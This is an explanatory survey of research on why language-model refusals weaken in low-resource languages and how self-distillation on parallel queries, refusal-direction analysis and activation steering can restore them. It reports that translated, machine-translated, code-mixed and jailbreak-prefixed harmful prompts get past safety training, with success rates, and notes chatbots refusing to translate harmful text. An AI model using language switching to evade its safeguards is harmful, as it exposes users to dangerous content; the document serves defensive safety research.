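# Teaching a language model to refuse in low-resource languages by distillation on parallel queries

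## The safety gap between languages, and what distillation is

A large language model learns from a very large body of writing which small pieces of text tend to follow which, and it writes one piece at a time. Before developers release a model as a chatbot, they usually train it further to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as making a weapon. This training doesn't carry over equally to all languages, so a model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer the same request in Swahili or Bengali.

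English is a high-resource language, meaning that a great deal of text exists for training models, while Swahili and Bengali are low-resource languages. To make a model safer in a low-resource language (the target language), a developer could collect safe answers written in that language and train on them. Parallel-query distillation instead trains the model to copy its own safe behaviour in English when it is queried in the target language. This requires only parallel queries, which are the same user request in two or more languages, without answers. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the main method of this kind, Multilingual Self-Distillation (MSD).

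### How models learn to refuse, and why mostly in English

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to teach a model to refuse. Developers train the model on prompts with written answers, which makes each word of those answers more probable. The model learns to refuse if even a small share of the examples pair a harmful prompt with a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a result from Bianchi and colleagues in which a model trained on data with about 5% refusals responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

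Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked as better. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on an Nvidia model, describes how to build such pairs. For a harmful prompt, the better answer is a safe one, and the worse is an unsafe one that the developers deliberately elicited from a model. For a harmless prompt, the worse answer is a refusal, because a model that learns only to refuse will start refusing harmless prompts too, a fault called over-refusal. *Command A* (2025), on Cohere's model for businesses, reports that supervised fine-tuning was the more efficient way to make the model safer, while preference tuning was crucial for limiting over-refusal.

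Safety training requires written material, most of which is in English. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* that the usual methods depend on large annotated datasets, benchmarks and human feedback, which many languages have little of or lack altogether. But a model learns to understand those languages during pre-training, the first and longest stage, which uses text in many languages. It can therefore learn enough Bengali to understand a harmful request without ever seeing an example of refusing one in Bengali.

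### The first measurements

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) were early to measure the problem, in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. They sorted languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Languages above 1% are high-resource, those between 0.1% and 1% are medium-resource, and those below 0.1% are low-resource. Vietnamese counts as high-resource, while Bengali counts as low-resource despite its some 285 million native speakers, because the categories depend on the amount of text rather than the number of speakers.

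They had native speakers translate 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages to create MultiJail, which later work still uses as a benchmark. GPT-4 then sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and invalid, where an invalid answer is not natural language or is unrelated to the query. Their unsafe rate is the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer.

| Model (2023) | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
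|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.63% | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% |
| GPT-4 | 0.95% | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% |

ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 28.25% of prompts in Bengali, well above its average across languages. When each prompt was tried in all nine languages and a single unsafe answer counted as a success, the success rate was 44.76% for ChatGPT and 27.30% for GPT-4. An attacker didn't need to know the languages, since machine-translated prompts worked slightly better than human translations (11.15% against 10.19% on average for ChatGPT).

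Deng and colleagues also put a jailbreak, a text built to get past safety training, in front of the prompts. ChatGPT's unsafe rate jumped to 72.06% in English and to an average of 80.92% in the other languages. Most of the difference between languages disappeared, but only because ChatGPT had become so unsafe in English. This matters for any method that transfers safety from English to other languages, because the jailbreak left little safety in English to transfer.

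Deng and colleagues also tried a remedy, which they called Self-Defence. They started from 50 English pairs of prompt and answer, 30% of them about unsafe requests, and had ChatGPT translate them into the nine languages. Fine-tuning ChatGPT on the resulting 500 pairs cut its average unsafe rate from 10.19% to 3.95%. But as they raised the share of unsafe examples, accuracy on general language tasks fell. They suspected this was because the training answers were too thin, mostly only a refusal and a short reason.

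Qin and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of answers that are either unsafe or invalid. If a model writes the target language badly, its ASR can be far higher than its unsafe rate, so the two measures are not directly comparable across papers.

### The gap as the 2026 review describes it

These figures are for models from 2023. *The Language Barrier*, by Shen, Tan and colleagues, reported the same pattern in 2024. A systematic review published by Lemofouet and colleagues in August 2026, which selected 50 papers from roughly 1,500, finds that the pattern persists. The recent papers in the review include a 2026 benchmark of twelve South Asian languages by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, in which safety declines steadily as language resources shrink, and one by Faruna, in which refusals weaken in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala.

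The review also describes problems beyond translated prompts. Mixing languages within one prompt weakens safeguards, which is a problem in places where people mix languages every day. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on a new language can damage its existing safety training even when the new data are harmless. Some harms are also local. An OpenAI open-weight model, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe, and a set of translated English prompts would be unlikely to include that case.

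The review is a better guide to the pattern of the safety gap than to its current size. Its most striking percentages, such as a 79% success rate for attacks in low-resource languages, come from tests of GPT-4 in 2023, so anyone working with a current model would need to measure the gap in that model.

The review reports two findings about the causes of the gap that are in some tension. Verma and Bharadwaj (2025) found that the internal features a model uses for safety cluster around high-resource languages. Wang and colleagues (2026) found that refusal has a shared internal direction across the languages in which a model is already safe. If the second finding holds widely, the model has a general capacity to refuse that a Swahili prompt fails to trigger, and distillation can build on it. But that capacity may be missing for a language that barely appeared in pre-training. Lemofouet and colleagues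 lean towards pessimism, calling the gains from alignment methods marginal wherever pre-training coverage is missing.

### The trouble with safe answers in the target language

The obvious fix is to collect more written answers in the target language to use as training targets. Qin and colleagues priced this for their own comparison, using GPT-4o to generate and translate everything, at $650 for supervised fine-tuning data and $1,200 for preference pairs. Those sums are small, but they cover only four training languages, and the text is machine-written. Native speakers who can check refusals about weapons or self-harm in Javanese cost extra, and a developer may not be able to find any.

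Quality is probably the harder part. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work on Hindi by Paul and colleagues (2025), in which 40,000 filtered translations did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another study from the review, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Without filtering, this raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 16.6 percentage points, apparently because some of the refusals were weak and the student models learned the wrong behavior from them. Filtering out those refusals reduced the damage.

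Parallel queries still have to be translated, and Qin and colleagues list poor query translations among their method's limitations. But these errors are in the text the model reads, whereas training on clumsily translated answers would teach it to write that way.

### Distillation, with the same model on both sides

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of one) in its vocabulary. After "I can't", a model might give 0.6 to "help", 0.2 to "assist" and tiny amounts to thousands of others. Fine-tuning on written answers uses only the token that the answer contains at each position, whereas in distillation a student model learns to reproduce all of a teacher model's probabilities.

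Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They argued that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may give a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot. A student model that copies these ratios learns how the teacher model generalises. On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146, but the small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities. The examples used for copying need no labels because the teacher supplies the targets, and all the cross-lingual work relies on this.

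Training needs a number for how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The usual choice is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it comes in two directions. Write q(a) for the teacher's probability of token a and π(a) for the student's:

forward KL = Σ q(a) · log( q(a) / π(a) )

reverse KL = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / q(a) )

Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the reverse KL, which MSD uses, is 0.2 · log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 · log(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36. The penalty comes from the second term, because the student puts 0.8 on a token to which the teacher gives only 0.1. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes this as typical of reverse KL, whereas forward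 KL gives more weight to the alternatives to which the teacher assigns high probability.

In self-distillation, the teacher and student start as the same model and differ only in the input each receives. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) gives the standard example, in which the student gets a problem and the teacher gets the same problem with a verified solution. The extra material is called the privileged context. The model predicts better with this context, and training helps it keep some of that improvement when the context is absent. For safety across languages, the privileged context is the English version of the query and an instruction to reason in English.

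Distillation can train the student on text written by the teacher (off-policy) or by the student itself (on-policy). *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares off-policy distillation to watching a chess grandmaster, who plays excellent moves in positions a novice will rarely reach, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of your own moves.

The distinction matters because errors compound. Suppose the student is asked something harmful in Swahili and begins by cheerfully agreeing to help. If every training text came from a teacher that refuses at once, the student has had no guidance on what to do after such an opening. On-policy training uses the teacher's probabilities at each token of the student's own text, including that opening. Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead the student after a bad beginning. Given three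 sentences of a harmful answer, the teacher may continue in the same way.

### Teaching through parallel inputs

Distillation across languages predates today's chatbots. Xu and Yang (2017), in *Cross-lingual Distillation for Text Classification*, trained a classifier on labelled English documents and ran it on the English half of a collection of translated pairs. They then trained a second classifier to give the same class probabilities for the other half, which was in German, French, Japanese or Chinese, since two texts with the same meaning should get the same scores. They believed this was the first use of distillation to bridge languages. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation*, applied the idea to sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. They trained a student model to give a translated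 sentence the same embedding that the teacher had given the original.

Later work dropped human labels. *FreeTransfer-X* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a developer has an English classifier but not its training data. The basic method trains a multilingual model to imitate the classifier on English text, then trains a small model in the target language to imitate the multilingual one. Adding machine translations of the English text to the first step, each paired with the English classifier's scores, raised average accuracy from 79.9% to 82.2%. A version whose multilingual model learned from human labels reached 79.8%.

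In *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Distillation for Answer Sentence Selection in Low-Resource Languages*, Gupta, Chadha and colleagues (2023) use the simplest form of the idea to train a model to pick the sentence that best answers a question. The teacher scores the English text, and the student learns to give the same scores to the same text in the target language. This method matched or beat fine-tuning on the same amount of human-labelled data. They state two assumptions behind it, that two models should give similar scores to translations of the same text and that the teacher stays accurate when its input is machine-translated.

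The supply of translations limits all of this. In *Cross-Lingual Text Classification with Minimal Resources by Transferring a Sparse Teacher*, Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano (2020) noted that Google Translate then covered 103 of about 4,000 written languages. Their method used as few as 20 translated words per task.

### From a score to a whole answer

A classifier's score can serve as a training target across languages. If an English classifier gives a review a 0.97 chance of being positive, a model reading the review in Japanese can be trained to match that number. The token probabilities of an English refusal cannot be used this way to teach a model to refuse in Swahili, because they are for English words in English order. Guo and colleagues had already met a milder form of this problem in tasks that label every word of a sentence. They left machine-translated text out of those tasks because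 labels could not be reliably transferred between the words of two languages.

The teacher has to answer in the target language while still drawing on English. MSD does this by giving the teacher the query in both English and the target language, and instructing it to reason in English before it answers. The teacher then provides probabilities for the target-language tokens that the student has to learn to produce.

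This means that the teacher, unlike a classifier, must be able to write the target language. A model can be safe in Javanese without giving useful answers in it. Of the open models that Deng and colleagues tested, Llama 2 had the lowest unsafe rate but gave many more invalid answers, and it tended to reply in English whatever language the user wrote in. It is also harder to assume that a query and its translation deserve the same response. Two versions of a question about weapons probably do deserve the same refusal, but a request whose harm depends on local custom may look harmless to a teacher reasoning in English.

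In order, the procedure is:

1. Test the model on harmful queries in English and in the target language, and go on only if it refuses reliably in English and can write the target language.
2. Gather harmful queries in both languages, without answers, and check the translations.
3. Set up a frozen copy of the model as the teacher, with both versions of the query and an instruction to reason in English and answer in the target language.
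4. Give the student the target-language query alone, and sample an answer from the student (on-policy) or from the teacher (off-policy).
5. Train the student to bring its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's along that answer.
6. Test the student on new queries, including some in unseen languages (those absent from the training), and count unsafe answers, invalid answers and over-refusals separately.
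7. Compare the result, and its cost, with other methods.

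## Checking whether there is safety to transfer

A model that answers a harmful request in Amharic may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. The answer looks the same either way, but the two cases require distillation to teach different things. If the model already recognises harm in Amharic, training only has to connect that recognition to a refusal. If it doesn't, it must also learn from the training queries what a harmful request in Amharic looks like.

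Even in English, a model can recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal. Strengthening the harmfulness signal made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal signal tended to make them refuse without changing how harmful they judged the instructions to be. Some jailbreaks weakened only the refusal signal, so the model answered a request that it still represented as harmful.

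### Refusal rates come first

The first measurement doesn't require access to the model's internals. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave three open models 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each of 23 languages. They grouped the languages by the same Common Crawl shares that Deng and colleagues used. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts each model refused.

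| Languages | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English alone | 89.5 | 97.9 | 92.7 | 93.4 |
| 10 high-resource | 85.6 | 94.5 | 83.5 | 87.9 |
| 7 medium-resource | 74.4 | 92.5 | 69.8 | 78.9 |
| 6 low-resource | 28.8 | 70.3 | 32.5 | 43.9 |

The averages hide large differences between models and languages. Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful prompts in Swahili, which leaves a developer little to fix. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so it wasn't distinguishing between them. Qwen also refused too many harmless prompts in Yoruba (39.8%), so its refusal rate on harmful prompts alone would greatly overstate how well it recognizes harm in that language.

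GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and counted garbled replies as failures to refuse, so part of the gap may come from garbled Amharic rather than harmful answers. When people checked 600 answers in low-resource languages, they agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 92.5%. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had classified the answer as a refusal and the person had not, so the true refusal rates are probably somewhat lower.

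### A score for harmfulness

To look for recognition, researchers read the model's activations. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. Write h(x) for the list at the last token of prompt x in one chosen layer. Take the mean of h over a set of harmful prompts and the mean over a set of harmless ones, and subtract:

r = mean of h(harmful) − mean of h(harmless)

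The harmfulness direction v is r divided by its own length. The harmfulness score of a prompt is its projection onto that direction, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up:

s(x) = h(x) · v

A high score means the prompt lies towards the harmful end. Several of the studies below call the same difference a refusal direction, because in English the prompts a model represents as harmful are mostly the ones it refuses.

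In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to other languages. They machine-translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages to make a dataset called PolyRefuse. When they deleted the English direction from a model's activations, the model began to answer harmful prompts in every language, so the direction has a causal role in refusal in other languages too.

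They blamed the safety gap on harmful and harmless prompts forming less distinct clusters outside English. Their figures fit this explanation only loosely. In Llama 3.1 8B, the clusters were better separated in Yoruba than in German (0.32 against 0.22 on a standard measure), yet the model answered 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. They attributed Yoruba's higher separation score to harmful prompts being close together but not far from the harmless ones.

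### Evidence that models recognise harm and don't act on it

Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and computed one direction from the ten high-resource languages pooled together. They deleted the direction at each layer in turn and chose the layer where this most reduced refusals of harmful prompts, which was layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama. They then scored prompts in the other languages.

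They measured separation with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages and far above chance for even the weakest low-resource ones, including several in which the model rarely refused.

However, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower than those in English or German, which left many of them below the range where the model refuses. Adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, and the lower-resource languages needed more of it.

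This suggested a repair without any training, which they call a few-shot latent gate. It works as follows:

1. Compute a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages, and describe every prompt by its scores along ten axes built from them.
2. Fit a small classifier on those ten numbers, using high-resource prompts plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language, and set its threshold.
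3. When a new prompt arrives, classify it once. If it looks harmful, add the pooled direction while the model writes. If it looks harmless, remove the direction.

Across the six low-resource languages, the refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% on harmful queries and from 9.9% to 12.7% on harmless ones. Selectivity, the difference between the two rates, rose from 34 to 54.5 points. With the same data, two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, reached 33.6 and 6.8, both below the unmodified models. The gate improved Llama's selectivity only with the 64 target-language examples, raising it from 26.6 to 41.5. Without them, selectivity fell to 19.0.

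In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were prompts that the classifier had mistaken for harmless. In Qwen, the classifier had flagged 68% of the remaining failures and the gate had added the direction, but the model still answered. In Amharic, the worst case, the gate flagged and Qwen still answered 52.1% of all harmful prompts. Some form of harm recognition was present in those cases, but strengthening it didn't produce a refusal.

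The results were similar for local harms. On IndoSafety, a benchmark of Indonesian and regional languages, the classifier missed only 2% to 3% of harmful prompts about region-specific sensitivities, but Qwen still answered 39% of those prompts after the gate had flagged them, and Llama answered about half.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, looked for the point at which recognizing harm stops leading to refusal. They studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. In its middle layers, the harmfulness directions for English and five Indian languages were nearly the same, with a cosine of about 0.90. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.) The English difference was longer, at 37.4 against 22 to 25 for the Indian languages.

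The change that produces the refusal occurred in late layers and was almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its many specialised sub-networks, and by the last layer the sub-networks most associated with harm in English were almost entirely different from those in the Indian languages. Adding the harmfulness direction at every step of the answer turned 65% of harmful completions into refusals, while the model refused only 4% of benign prompts. These results are good evidence that the model recognised harm but failed to act on it by refusing, though they come from one model and from languages it was built to handle.

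### Recognising harm, or recognising alarming words?

A high AUC is less convincing when the harmless prompts are easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. PolyRefuse takes its harmless prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions such as requests to explain or rewrite something. A model could separate those from requests about weapons by topic alone.

Balani and Panda (2026) tested this in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* as a direct reply to Aziz and colleagues. They trained a classifier on English activations and applied it to nine other languages. One test used harmful prompts and unrelated Alpaca instructions. The other used XSTest, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The table gives AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B.

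| Language | Unrelated harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

In Amharic the classifier did little better than chance. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from Cohere, showed nearly the same pattern. Bad translation explains at most some of the drop, because round-trip translation preserved Telugu and Vietnamese prompts about equally well, yet Telugu lost 0.208 and Vietnamese only 0.019. The models may also do worse because they cut Telugu and Amharic words into many small tokens, but with only nine languages Balani and Panda couldn't separate that effect from the general shortage of text.

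The harmful prompts also differed between the two tests, so the harmless prompts may not account for the whole drop. Still, the result weakens the claim that recognition is intact. A model may detect that an Amharic prompt is about poison without distinguishing a request to poison someone from a question about keeping children safe. The gate could still raise refusals using that weaker signal. Kompella and Mahajan paired every harmful prompt with a harmless twin and still found a shared direction, so the objection is weaker for the Indian languages in Sarvam-30B.

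### How much of the English signal survives

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a much bleaker conclusion from Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They built a dataset called LoDNA from Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected machine translations to produce a literal version of each prompt, then wrote a localised version with the same harmful intent, phrased as people in the community would naturally put it.

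Their main measure is the retained component. Compute the difference r for English and again for the target language. The retained component is the part of the target difference that lies along the English one, as a share of the English length:

retained = (r_English · r_target) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

A language that behaved exactly like English would score 100%. These are the results for literal prompts at layer 16:

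| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama kept more than 10%, and half of the values were negative. Localised prompts gave similar figures, with 27.7% for Swahili in Llama. The models also assigned only about 1% probability to starting a response with any of the listed stock refusals, in either English or the target language.

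Oppong and colleagues interpret this as a failure to connect the target language to English safety. Literal and localised prompts produced almost the same difference within each language, with cosines of 0.95 or more, so they infer that the models encode the concepts but don't connect them to refusal. That inference is weak because both differences subtract the same set of safe prompts, which alone would make them similar.

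Some answers suggest a more basic problem, that the models have a weak grasp of these languages. Qwen replied to one Twi prompt in French, saying that the question seemed to be in Wolof, and its Amharic often broke down into corrupted script. Yet Twi has the highest retained component of the four languages in Qwen, so the measure is a poor guide to whether a model understands a language.

### A toy example in which both results hold

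Near-perfect separation is compatible with a retained component under 10%, because they measure different things. In an example with invented numbers, a model refuses any prompt with a harmfulness score of at least 5, and scores within each group differ from their mean by only about 0.1.

| Toy scores | Harmful mean | Harmless mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Target language | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

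In the target language, almost every harmful prompt scores above every harmless one, so the AUC is close to 1. The gap between the two groups is 0.8, compared with 10 in English, so the target language retains 8% of the signal. No score comes near 5, so the model refuses nothing. Aziz and colleagues would be right to report that harm is still separable, and Oppong and colleagues would be right to report that almost none of the English signal survives.

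The example also shows why a few labelled prompts can help so much. A threshold of 0.6 separates the harmful target-language prompts from the harmless ones, and a gate that adds 5 to everything above it makes the model refuse the harmful prompts without affecting the harmless ones.

But shrinking a gap cannot make it negative, and the gap for Amharic in Llama is −7.4%. Harmful Amharic prompts therefore scored lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction. If the scores have a typical distribution, the AUC would be below 0.5, yet Aziz and colleagues found AUCs well above 0.5 for every low-resource language in the same model.

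The positive values are low mostly because the target-language differences pointed in a different direction from the English one, and less because they were shorter. Dividing each retained component by the matching cosine shows that they were roughly 0.3 to 0.6 times as long as the English difference, so they would have retained 30% to 60% if they had pointed the same way.

The choice of safe prompts is one possible reason the two studies' results differ. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless prompts in every language. Oppong and colleagues took safe English prompts from one dataset and safe target-language text from others, which for Twi was a collection of parallel sentences. The differences they measured between harmful and safe text may therefore partly reflect the kind of text. This can't fully explain the results, since Hausa and Swahili used safe text from the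 same multilingual source but had results of −1.6% and 27.3% in Llama. The two studies also examined different layers of Llama, 10 in one and 16 in the other.

### Which language and which layer to read

The choice of layer may matter a good deal, because a reading at one layer could miss a signal that is present at another. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to PolyRefuse and repeated the method of Wang and colleagues on Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. At layer 30, where the English direction works best, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it. The Bashkir direction matched the English one best at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction did so at layers 20 to 25.

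Ivanova's main finding is that transfer depends on how safe the model already is in the source language. Deleting the English direction raised compliance to at least 97% in all four languages, and deleting the Belarusian direction worked nearly as well. Deleting the Bashkir direction left compliance in English almost unchanged, at 5.9%. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't work reliably in any language. That is a little strong for Tajik, since deleting its direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%.

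Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. So it made the model safer in all three languages, but helped least where the model was least safe. This result comes from a single model and from machine translations that no native speaker checked, but it suggests that a developer should take the direction from English, not from a target language in which the model hardly ever refuses.

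Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested how well refusal training in English carries over to other languages. They used preference tuning to restore the ability to refuse in Llama models from which others had removed it. Training the 70B model on English pairs alone cut its average rate of harmful answers in six lower-resource European languages from 68.7% to 9.1%, though the rate in Slovenian was still 19.8%. Training on pairs in all twelve of the study's languages cut the average to 0.8%. Llama has probably seen far more Slovenian than Twi, so the result is encouraging mainly for languages that the model already handles well.

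### A short test before distilling

None of these studies distilled a student on parallel queries, so the test below and its implications for distillation are inferences from their results. The test requires access to the model's activations, which anyone able to train the model will have.

1. Collect a few hundred harmful queries and as many harmless ones in similar wording, in English and in the target language, and have a fluent speaker check them. Wang and colleagues used 128 of each to compute a direction.
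2. Run the model on all of them and count refusals, real answers and garbled replies separately.
3. Compute the English harmfulness direction from half of the queries, at several layers. Score the other half in both languages, and compare the AUCs and the average scores.
4. Add the English direction while the model answers in the target language, at several strengths, and count refusals of harmful and harmless queries again.

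| Result | Likely meaning | What it implies for distillation |
|---|---|---|
| The model often complies in English | There is little safety to copy | Improve English first, since the teacher would pass on its own failures |
| High AUC on look-alike queries, low scores, and refusals return when the direction is added | The model recognises harm and doesn't act on it | The strongest case for distillation; try a gate as well, since it needs no training |
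| High AUC on look-alike queries, but adding the direction changes little | The break lies between recognition and the written refusal | Still worth a trial, because training can change the later layers that write the refusal |
| High AUC only against unrelated harmless queries | The model picks up topic or wording | Expect over-refusal, and include look-alike harmless queries in training |
| AUC near 0.5 at every layer | The model doesn't recognise harm, or doesn't understand the language | A poor candidate; more training on ordinary text in the language should probably come first |

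There is no established cut-off for a high AUC, and the answer may differ between models for the same language. Amharic in Qwen has an AUC of 0.561 on look-alike prompts, so it would probably fall in one of the last two rows.

Distillation is still possible even in the case described in the last row, since the teacher can refuse based on the English query. But a student trained on a few thousand target-language queries might learn to refuse whenever certain words appear. It could then do well on test queries that resemble the training set but fail to refuse harmful requests with unfamiliar wording.

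## Preparing the parallel queries and counting the cost

Qin and colleagues took all their parallel training queries from XSafety. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety to test models, but it can also be used for training because every query exists in ten languages.

### What XSafety contains

XSafety has 2,800 source queries, 200 for each of 14 safety issues. Its languages are English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Bengali, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and German. Seven issues are ordinary kinds of harm, such as crime, insults and risks to mental health. Six are instruction attacks, which are worded to steer the model, for example by giving it a role to play. The last is a set of multiple-choice questions on physical safety.

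Some of the mental-health queries express despair and call for support rather than a refusal. A teacher that answers each query separately can handle these cases, whereas a stock refusal would be a poor target for them.

Most of the English queries are translations, because 13 of the 14 issues come from a Chinese dataset. Wang, Tu and colleagues removed queries tied to China by hand and ran the rest through Google Translate. They then paid professional translators $3,000 to proofread everything twice and to adapt the wording where a literal version wouldn't convey the harm in another culture. The translators changed 15.5% of the text in the first round and 3.4% in the second, and over 99% of a random tenth passed a final inspection. MSD's published results therefore come from unusually clean queries, and a developer using raw machine translation may get worse results.

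### Which languages to include

Qin and colleagues trained on only four of the ten languages (English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali) but tested on all ten, which also include Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese. XSafety has no Swahili or Javanese queries, because Wang, Tu and colleagues chose widely spoken languages in which models could already converse.

MSD's results in Swahili and Javanese are therefore evidence of transfer to unseen languages. They don't show how much better the student would have done with training queries in those languages. Bengali is the only low-resource language used in both training and testing.

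A developer who wants a safer model in Swahili should probably include Swahili queries, because the teacher can then correct the student's Swahili answers directly. Relying on transfer from other languages is a reasonable fallback if nobody can check the translations, but it may not work well. Llama 3 8B became much safer in Swahili without any Swahili training queries, while Qwen3-8B still gave invalid answers to about half of the Swahili test queries.

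Newer collections cover more languages. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides prompts in English and ten African languages, including Swahili, Amharic, Twi and Wolof. Each African language has between 948 and 980 training prompts and about 1,000 test prompts, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The dataset also includes written answers, which MSD would not use.

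### Professional or machine translation

Most projects start with machine translation and have people correct it. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) did this for seven Southeast Asian languages and found that a shared machine draft kept different annotators' versions consistent. Annotators could also make the wording ruder or more natural, since people who ask for harmful things rarely write formally.

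The best translation software depends on the language. *CREST* (2025), a paper on a multilingual safety filter, used open translation models for most high-resource languages and all Indian languages, and GPT-4.1 for the other low-resource languages.

Chatbots sometimes refuse to translate harmful text, so *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) switched to Google Translate after early trials. Qin and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate one of their test sets and told it not to censor or summarise. However, Lemofouet and colleagues report one advantage of chatbots from Paul and colleagues' work on Hindi, where a large Llama model left code, formulas and web links intact while standard translation software corrupted them.

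The drafts need human correction, for which *AfriGuard* employed 45 people: three native speakers and a coordinator for each language, plus five other staff. They checked whether each translation sounded natural and kept the original's safe or unsafe intent. Because the material included hate speech and self-harm, Azime and colleagues also provided safety training, extra time, breaks and access to support.

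### When the two versions ask for different things

A mistranslation can give MSD's teacher and student different requests. Suppose the English query is "How do I start someone else's car without the key?" but the Swahili version means only "How do I start a car?" The teacher refuses the English query, so the student learns to refuse the harmless Swahili one.

The opposite error, where the English version loses the harmful part, is more dangerous because the teacher may answer helpfully and the student then learns to comply with a harmful request. The teacher also has the target-language text and might notice the mismatch, but it is least reliable in that language. Qin and colleagues didn't measure how much poor translation the method can tolerate.

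The car example is adapted from the rating instructions in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), where human raters score translations from 1 (unintelligible) to 5 (fluent and fully faithful). A translation that loses the harmful meaning in this way gets only a 2 or 3, even if its grammar is perfect, so fluency alone is a poor test of a parallel query.

Estimates of the translation error rate vary. For *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), annotators reviewed 100 Google-translated harmful prompts in each language and judged about 97% of the translations accurate. Because the sample is small, three errors in 100 could still mean a true error rate as high as about 8%.

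Models can also check the translations. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a study of AI agents, used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to judge whether translated requests kept the same action, target and constraints. The two models passed between 86.5% and 100% of the requests. At 86.5%, a set the size of XSafety would contain about 380 faulty queries per language. A third model checked the lower-resource languages, and the researchers repeated part of the work with a different translator.

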